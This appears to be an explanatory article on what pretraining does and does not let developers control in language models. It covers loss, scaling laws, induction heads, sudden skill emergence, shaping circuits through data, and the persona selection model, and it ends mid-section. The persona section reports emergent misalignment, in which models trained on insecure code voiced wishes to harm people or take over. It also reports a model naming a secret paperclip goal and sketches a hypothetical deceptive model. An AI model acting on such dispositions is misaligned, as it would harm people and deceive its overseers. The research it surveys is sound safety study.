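# The limits of controlling a language model's behaviour through pretraining

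## What developers set in pretraining and what training produces

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making one. Developers start with a network full of random numbers, feed it trillions of tokens of text, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the text well. Later stages turn this predictor into the assistant or agent that people use.

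Developers have much more direct control over what goes into pretraining than over what it produces. This matters to AI safety because the result includes the model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, such as honesty or power-seeking.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Good prediction takes more than grammar. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about literature. A network can learn stereotypes in the same way it learns facts. Jurafsky and Martin note that a network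 trained on text that often contains "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

### What developers choose

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six models with their training data, code and logs, so anyone can see the choices behind them. The largest model has 379 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another.

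| Choice | What it settles | Setting in the largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The text that the network learns to predict | 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text |
| Tokenizer | How text divides into tokens | A vocabulary of 250,624 tokens |
| Architecture | The layout of the computation | A transformer with 61 layers, most of which send each token to 8 of 192 small "expert" networks |
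| Loss | The quantity that training reduces | Error in predicting the next token |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns errors into changes of weight | AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent |
| Learning-rate schedule | How large the changes are, and when | A rise over 4,500 steps to a peak of 0.00014, which then holds apart from a brief re-warming when the data mix changed |
| Batch size | How much text lies behind each change | About 34 million tokens |

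Developers also set a random seed, a number the software uses to generate a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

Developers have the most freedom in choosing the corpus. Laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more text than they finally use, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, so choosing a corpus largely means deciding what to leave out. Developers rely on small experiments for the other settings. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of a model's size, and extrapolated from that relationship. It halved its planned batch size after half-size batches cut the final training loss of three small models by 2.7% to 5.1%. It chose its data mix based on the benchmark scores it predicted for full-size models. These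 tests measured the models' text prediction and skill, but not their dispositions.

Developers write the training code, and training produces the model's weights. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a small ChatGPT-style system by the programmer Andrej Karpathy in which about 8,000 lines of code cover training, running the model and a web interface. A reader could search that code for a rule about, say, flattery and would not find one. How the model responds to a flattering question depends on its weights. So do its circuits, the groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on such mechanisms, stresses that circuits form, change and sometimes disappear during training.

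### The loss and a single step of training

Training needs one number that measures how badly the network predicts, and for language models that number is cross-entropy. At each position in the text, the network has given some probability p to the token that really comes next. The cost at that position is −ln p, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The loss is the average cost over all T positions:

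L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, and the network gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. They cost 0.693 and 1.386 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and the mean loss is 1.04. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

perplexity = e^L = e^1.04 ≈ 2.83

On average, the network was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.83 tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity. A network that spread its probability evenly over the whole K2-Horizon vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4 nats. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity is a good comparison only between models with the same tokenizer, because the average depends on how many tokens the tokenizer divides the text into.

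At each position, the pretraining loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct token. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong tokens, or on the computation that produced these probabilities.

One step of training goes as follows. The program draws a batch of text and runs the network over it. At every position the network gets the true preceding tokens, whatever it predicted earlier, and produces its probabilities for the next one. The program computes the average loss. Backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the output to the input, then finds how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient. The optimiser moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

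new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

AdamW refines this by using running averages of recent gradients and by shrinking the weights slightly at each step. A step might raise the probability of the second token in the example from 0.25 to 0.26, which would lower its loss from 1.386 to 1.347 nats. The program then draws the next batch. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 such steps.

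Each training step changes weights throughout the network, so it also changes predictions on text that was not in the batch. Generalisation depends on these wider changes, but they also cause side effects. A developer who adds documents to a corpus knows which predictions the documents will directly affect, but has to run experiments to find out what else will change.

### From pretraining to a finished model

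The three main stages of training are pretraining, midtraining and post-training. Midtraining and post-training each start from the previous stage's checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights.

Midtraining keeps the task of predicting the next token but uses a smaller and more carefully selected mix of data, usually with a falling learning rate. The K2 Team spent about 1.9 trillion tokens on it and, in the same stage, increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. The architecture and tokenizer can stay unchanged, as they did in the midtraining that the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes, which used 1.26 trillion tokens per model. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) found no standard definition, so they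 supplied a working one in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*.

The network at this point is a base model, which continues text. The RLHF Book gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it generates George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida and John McCain.

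Post-training makes such a model answer like an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to predict example answers to instructions, with methods that reward some outputs over others, such as preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts at a task. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used all three in *Olmo 3*. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base-model training on up to 1,024 processors and about 9 days of post-training. They made several finished models from the Olmo 3 base, including one that reasons at length before answering and one that replies directly.

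OpenAI has described a similar division in its own process, where pre-training teaches a model to predict and reason, and post-training aligns it with human values. In current practice the two stages are less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in their midtraining data, and the K2 Team included records of AI agents at work in theirs, already in the format of its chat system. A base model from 2025 or 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what training on web text alone would produce.

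"Starting state" has two senses in this sequence. For pretraining it means the random initial weights. For post-training it means the base model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a compact notation for the whole chain:

M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]]

Reading from the inside out, random weights go into pretraining, the result goes into midtraining, and the result of that goes into post-training.

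Random initial weights hold no information about any text, and developers choose only a recipe for drawing them and a seed. If training starts from a base model instead, the weights hold everything the network has learned so far, and developers can test several candidates before committing to one. They can also combine weights to make a starting model that no single run produced. Ettinger and colleagues merged the weights of two parallel midtraining runs, and the K2 Team began its largest model's midtraining from the average of four checkpoints.

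The same later training can produce different results depending on the base model. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues varied the midtraining data for models with a billion parameters and kept the fine-tuning procedure fixed. After fine-tuning on Python code, models midtrained on a mix with 20% code reached a loss of 1.888, against 2.174 for those that had seen only general web text. A mix with some general instruction data made no difference to the loss. These results concern skill at prediction and leave open whether dispositions carry over in the same way.

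### Unspecified, unpredictable, uncontrollable

Developers do not write a model's weights. The claims that nobody can foresee what training will produce, and that nobody can steer it, go further. All three are easy to conflate, but the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The training code is enough to show that developers do not specify the structure a network learns. This is as true of a network that adds two numbers as it is of a chatbot. The loss does not determine that structure either, because many different networks can reach the same loss and still behave differently on new inputs, which researchers call underspecification. The outcome of training can still be predictable, since a process can produce much the same result every time even if nobody specified that result in advance.

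How predictable the outcome of pretraining is depends on what one tries to forecast. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying how models develop during training, note that developers can predict a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget. Four of the K2-Horizon models, which differ in size by nearly a factor of ten, followed almost the same loss curve once the team had put them on a common scale. But Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that the curve averages many kinds of prediction, so a network might learn grammar and word meaning at quite different times without the curve showing it. As for behaviour, Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers seldom say before a run what they expect the model to do. For many dispositions nobody has yet tried to make a forecast, which is weaker evidence of unpredictability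 than a long list of failed forecasts would be.

Developers can test their control over a model's behaviour by changing one part of training, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the behaviour changes as intended and stays changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, challenges the assumption that pretraining yields a fairly neutral material for later stages to shape. According to the summary in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more, while documents about aligned AI looked promising as a remedy. The choice of text changed the models' behaviour even though nobody specified their circuits. OpenAI also notes that the earlier work left several questions untested, including whether such effects survive the post-training that the most capable models go through. "Uncontrollable"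 is therefore too strong as a general description of models' behaviour, but how much control developers have still needs to be measured.

Biderman and colleagues divide the possible achievements into three steps: predicting the result of training, intervening while it runs, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the desired properties. They think each step requires the one before it. They also grant that a developer could reach a desired property by searching through enough configurations, without being able to explain why the successful one works. In the history of flight, which they use as a parallel, the Wright brothers worked from tables of wind-tunnel measurements before anyone had a full theory of aerodynamics. Some control can come before understanding, but such control gives little assurance about untested conditions.

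### Two uses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings in this field. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes them. In the older sense, from the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it is hard to work out from the system's parts. Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the word this way when he writes that AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

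The newer sense of "emergent" covers only abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger and that could not be predicted from trends in smaller models. It spread with a 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, mainly by researchers at Google. A standard example is three-digit addition, which models did badly up to a certain size and much better beyond it. In 2023, researchers at Stanford argued that the jump came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that accuracy on individual digits had improved smoothly as models grew.

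In the older sense, calling an ability emergent means only that nobody specified it. In the newer sense, it means that the ability could not be predicted from smaller models, which a good enough forecast could disprove. Neither sense implies anything about whether developers can control the ability. A warning that deception may "emerge" in larger models could mean that no one will have programmed it, which is certain, or that there will be no sign of it in smaller models, which only experiments can show.

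## How circuits, skills and characters form during pretraining

Researchers can find components in a pretrained transformer that copy repeated text, as well as internal patterns that correspond to sarcasm or secrecy. None of these exist in the random initial weights. The best-understood case is a circuit that continues repeated text.

### The induction head

A transformer handles text as a list of vectors, one for each token, and every layer updates them. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. At position i, a head gives a weight to every position j up to that point, and then adds up what it reads at those positions according to the weights:

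a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The query q, key k and value v are vectors that the head computes from the tokens' current vectors, and d is the number of dimensions in each query and key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The grid of weights is the head's attention pattern, which tends to be roughly uniform before the head has learned anything.

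Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit of two heads that continues "A B … A" with "B". Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit raises the probability of "sat" as follows:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
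2. In a later layer, an induction head working at the second "cat" gives most of its weight to positions that record a preceding "cat". Here that is the position of "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" into its output, which makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

Induction heads are part of a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. It works for any A and B without storing facts about them, so researchers can detect induction heads by testing a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

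Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training for the larger models. In-context learning, the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text, improved in the same window. The loss at the 500th token went from less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th to about 0.4 nats below, and the gap stayed there. No scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the shift.

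The new circuit made some predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it had already appeared in the text. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning, since the two could form at the same time without one causing the other. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired much more in-context learning than before, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large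 models, the evidence was mostly correlational and came from as few as 15 checkpoints per run.

Nobody specifies induction heads, but people can predict when they will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when they form, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text and how reliable the repeats are. In a much simplified setting, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace during training. Three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's formation, which took time proportional to the square of the context length.

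### Sparse attention patterns and sudden skills

Other skills also appear suddenly when heads learn where to attend. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints per training run. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The tasks included finishing a repeated run of digits and indirect object identification, as in completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

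For each run, they searched for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction. Its probability typically stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so these jumps cannot come from all-or-nothing scoring, which Stanford researchers had blamed for apparent jumps in three-digit addition. Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average, but the timing varied with the random seed, and some of the smaller models never learned to finish the digits.

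The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, often in several heads at once. To test whether the earlier checkpoint lacked the skill because it lacked these patterns, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the first checkpoint with the skill and the one just before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later one. They didn't change the weights, so the head still used its own values, but from different positions. They tried this on every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads all at once, which recovered most of the missing performance.

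The earlier network could therefore already perform much of the computation, and its main failure was not attending to the right positions. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the test does not show that only these heads could have produced the skill.

Natural language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In one task, a model sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each later bit is the parity of three of the random bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A fixed matrix, which the model does not see, determines which three. A one-layer transformer learned this task in sudden steps separated by long stretches of almost no progress. Each drop in the loss came when attention heads learned to attend to the correct positions for another row of the matrix.

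The number of candidate patterns gives a rough idea of why this is hard. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. In the experiments, patterns that used about half the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32 bits, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the simplest patterns, which use one bit or all of them.

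The researchers then added a multiple of A to the attention scores before the softmax, which biased every head towards the correct positions. The model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. A second task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each new cell depends on a small neighbourhood in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct attention pattern, the initial period without progress shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

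A designer can therefore build in a structure when the right structure is already known. In the parity task, the matrix A specifies this structure completely, but nobody has a comparable specification for honesty or for most of what a language model learns. Architecture can help without one, but the benefit varies by task. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions through a fixed learned matrix instead of attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that their Pythia experiments cover elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

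### Choosing data to produce a chosen circuit

Developers can influence circuits indirectly, through the training data. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tries to work backwards from a desired internal structure to the data that would produce it. Its method comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function.

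A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability concentrates in distinct regions, or internal models, and learning can be understood as selection between them as the amount of data grows, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) summarises the theory. Two properties of a region decide how well it does. One is its loss L. The other is its local learning coefficient λ, which measures how finely the weights must be set to stay close to that loss:

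λ = −lim_{ε→0} log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)]

Here vol(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best one in the region. If the loss rises like a bowl in all d directions, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2), and λ is d/2. If the weights can move in many directions without affecting the loss, λ is smaller, and the theory counts the solution as simpler. After n examples, the log-odds of region A against region B are approximately

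n × (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) × ln n

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B's but a learning coefficient 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, A's lower loss gives it an advantage of 10, while B's simplicity gives it an advantage of about 69, so B is strongly favoured. After 10,000 examples, these advantages are 100 and 92, so A is favoured. A gradual increase in data can thus produce an abrupt change of solution.

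When two solutions have the same loss, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner would prefer the one with the lower λ. Real training uses gradient descent, which is assumed to find the same solutions. Wang and Murfet describe this assumption as a hypothesis with some support.

To choose data, they measure susceptibilities, which give the change in some measure of internal structure when the training data shift slightly. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the structure by dμ = χ dh. Reversing this gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure:

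dh = χ⁺ dμ_target

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.

The first main experiment used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Wang and Murfet identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit and trained new models that gave errors on those tokens zero, one, two or four times the usual weight. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of zero and formed sooner at weights of two and four. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. The intervention was not perfectly targeted, because removing the repeated patterns also changed how the models responded to numbers and word endings.

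A second experiment tested which of two algorithms small transformers learn when trained to decide whether strings of brackets are correctly formed. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each kind. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

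Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on the original data and 100 on each of two modified sets. The models trained on the original data averaged 0.310 accuracy on the omitted strings, and most of them learned to count. One modified set added strings that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets, a type of example that raised λ for the nesting solution. All 100 models trained on this set learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.004. The other set added examples intended to favour nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.497. The additions moved the models towards one rule or the other even though both rules give the same answer on every added example.

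The attempt to favour nesting worked, though not in the way the researchers had planned. They meant to raise λ for the counting solution, but λ fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. They suggest that the formula, which assumes tiny changes in the data, may not hold for changes this large.

These are the clearest demonstrations so far of choosing an internal structure through data, but the method starts from trained models that already contain the structures of interest. The largest K2-Horizon model has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the language model in the first experiment. Wang and Murfet also say the link between their measurements and safety-relevant behaviour needs further study.

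### The order in which skills appear

Ordinary pretraining is also more regular than the sudden appearance of individual skills suggests. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. They ran the tasks on checkpoints from ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

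A skill counted as acquired when accuracy first passed 80%. Copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to came early in all the models. Changes of letter case followed, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder tasks such as multistep arithmetic came late. Spearman's rank correlation between the orders in which two models acquired skills is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, even though the models came from four families and had different training data.

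How closely models agree on the order in which they acquire skills depends on how acquisition is defined. When Liu, Sun and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. A weak model can reach most of its own best score early without being any good at the task. Their main measure also places all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its ordering, which may raise the agreement between models that fail at the same tasks. The result supports a shared order in which skills become usable, but it is weaker evidence about how each skill develops.

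Composite skills usually appeared no earlier than their component tasks (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases the composite appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved the task of giving a word's first letter.

The researchers also estimated how accuracy on a composite task changed over training without using that task's own scores. They recorded the model's average internal activity when it answered each task correctly, then estimated the task's accuracy curve from those of tasks with similar activity. The estimates had an average R² across tasks of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect fit. Accuracy on tasks that produce similar internal activity therefore tends to change in similar ways during training.

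The method requires a network that can already do the held-out task at least some of the time, and it uses the other tasks' scores from the same training run, so it does not forecast a run before it starts.

Skills can appear in a stable order even when their timing varies randomly, as it does in the Pythia experiments. For example, copying can come before arithmetic in nearly every run, even if the step at which each appears differs between runs. But the shared order covers only tasks with right answers, so it doesn't show whether character traits appear as regularly.

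### Characters learned from text

Networks also represent traits such as anger or truthfulness internally. Researchers can sometimes steer a model's writing towards an emotion or style by applying a linear transformation to its internal vectors. This starts to work only at an intermediate stage of training, as the concept becomes easier to separate from others in those vectors. The stage differs even between closely related concepts such as anger and sadness.

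In text, traits appear together in people and characters. In one story given to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this plausibly, a network has to represent what each character wants and knows.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use this idea to explain how AI assistants behave. A persona is a consistent set of traits, values and style that a model can simulate, and the authors, who work at Anthropic, propose that pretraining teaches a network a large range of them. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts:

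1. Pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, including possible versions of the Assistant, the character that answers users.
2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example makes personas that would have given that answer more likely, and the others less likely.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation itself can shift which version of the Assistant appears.
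4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

The update has the form of Bayes' rule. For a training example with input x and answer y,

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

The table applies it to a single example in which the Assistant writes insecure code that nobody asked for. The numbers are invented.

| Persona | Probability before | Chance of writing the code | Probability after |
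|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 20% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 30% | 60% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 90% | 20% |

Carelessness is the most likely explanation for the insecure code, but malice is now 20 times more probable than before. A malicious persona would do other harmful things too, so training on insecure code could affect the model's behaviour far outside programming.

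Models trained to write insecure code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not cause broad misalignment when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code on request is evidence of obedience, not malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that there were 38 US states.

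Researchers also point to behaviour that post-training does not obviously explain. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started a Claude model's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

Some evidence from inside the networks suggests that post-training draws on characters already learned in pretraining. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal vectors that tracks how assistant-like a character is, and this direction already exists in base models. But as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, structures left over from pretraining may be easier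 to interpret with current methods than structures formed later, so the evidence could overstate how much a finished model reuses.

Behaviour unlike that of any person or character in the training text would be evidence against the theory. Possible examples include assistants claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one contradicting itself within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a network simulating a character badly, much as a novelist who does not know the boiling point of water may give a scientist in the story the wrong figure. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with odd behaviour unless one also knows what the network was capable of writing.

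A coin-flip test gives clearer evidence against the strongest version of the idea, that a finished assistant still only predicts text. A user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and the model has to continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the finished model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may have spread to the network's other predictions, but they do not rule out that the network has acquired preferences of its own.

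They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. In one of their examples, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate someone who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would be deceptive even though none of its characters was lying, and studying the Assistant's honesty would not reveal the problem.

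In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as well. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from poorly trained programmers, so a model that learned to write it and stayed harmless would also have seemed to fit the theory. Marks replied that the training examples looked more deliberate than ordinary mistakes, and that the relevant measure is the increase in malicious behaviour over the original model. The commenter granted that the bird-name result was harder to explain either way. The commenter mainly asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and that request still stands because most of the evidence consists of results that the theory explains afterwards.

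Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to create more opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any persona. But their impression was that the persona theory did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

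## What can be forecast from scale: loss, capabilities and dispositions

Developers can forecast some properties of a large model before training it by training a series of small ones and extrapolating. This works very well for the loss, which averages over a huge number of predictions and changes smoothly as models grow. It works less well for performance on particular tasks, and even less well for dispositions, because a model can reach a low loss whether or not it tends to be honest.

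### The scaling law for loss

Scaling laws are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For a 2022 study, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and described their final loss with this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The three terms add up to the loss:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. No model can be certain which word follows "For dinner we had".
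- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from the runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents α and β are small, so returns diminish quickly. For example, doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the size term.

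DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models illustrate the trade-off between the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, which gives the two models similar compute budgets of about 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ operations, respectively.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
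| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla comes out ahead with a quarter of the parameters. For a fixed budget, the best split is the one at which a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens would lower the loss by the same amount:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so DeepMind should have used the same budget to train a smaller model on more text.

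OpenAI relied on this kind of regularity for GPT-4 because repeated tuning isn't feasible for a run of that size. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. These included the final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was very close to the prediction, and the pass rate on a subset of programming problems.

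Such forecasts assume that the training recipe stays the same. Changing the text, tokenizer, architecture or optimiser can change the curve's constants. Small runs can also be a poor guide to which changes are worth making. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new training methods help little or even do harm at small scale, but help more as compute grows.

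The law also does not predict when a given loss will be reached. It relates the loss to N and D, and how soon anyone will train a model of a given size depends on money, chips and research.

### From the loss to a task score

Four steps lead from a planned training run to a score on, say, a test of arithmetic:

1. The scaling law turns size and data into an average loss over a broad sample of text.
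2. The average loss has to be turned into the probability that the model gives to correct answers on this test. Arithmetic makes up only a tiny part of that average.
3. A program turns the model's probabilities into actual answers, by sampling or by taking the likeliest option.
4. A scoring rule turns the answers into a number.

Of the three, only loss has a well-tested law relating it to scale. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to the lack of a similar law for capabilities in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In one of their examples, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. Loss fell smoothly over the same range. Someone who had only the smaller models could have forecast the largest one's loss, but would have had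 little reason to expect that it could add three-digit numbers.

Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that spread the newer sense of "emergent". They noted that a strict scoring rule could hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford turned this caveat into the main explanation a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

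Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily down the table, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look even more sudden. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per token would answer fewer than one in 1,000 questions correctly on average, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

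Besides rescoring arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

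If the scoring rule fully explains sudden jumps, they should be predictable. A developer could forecast accuracy per token from small models and raise it to the 20th power to predict the score on a 20-token answer. But this magnifies small errors. A forecast of 0.95 per token predicts a score of 36%, while the actual score will be 29% if the true value is 0.94, or 44% if it is 0.96. A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all.

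The Pythia experiments showed that scoring rules cannot explain every jump. Other researchers have found tasks where the jump remains under gentler metrics. A third possible explanation is chance differences between random seeds.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

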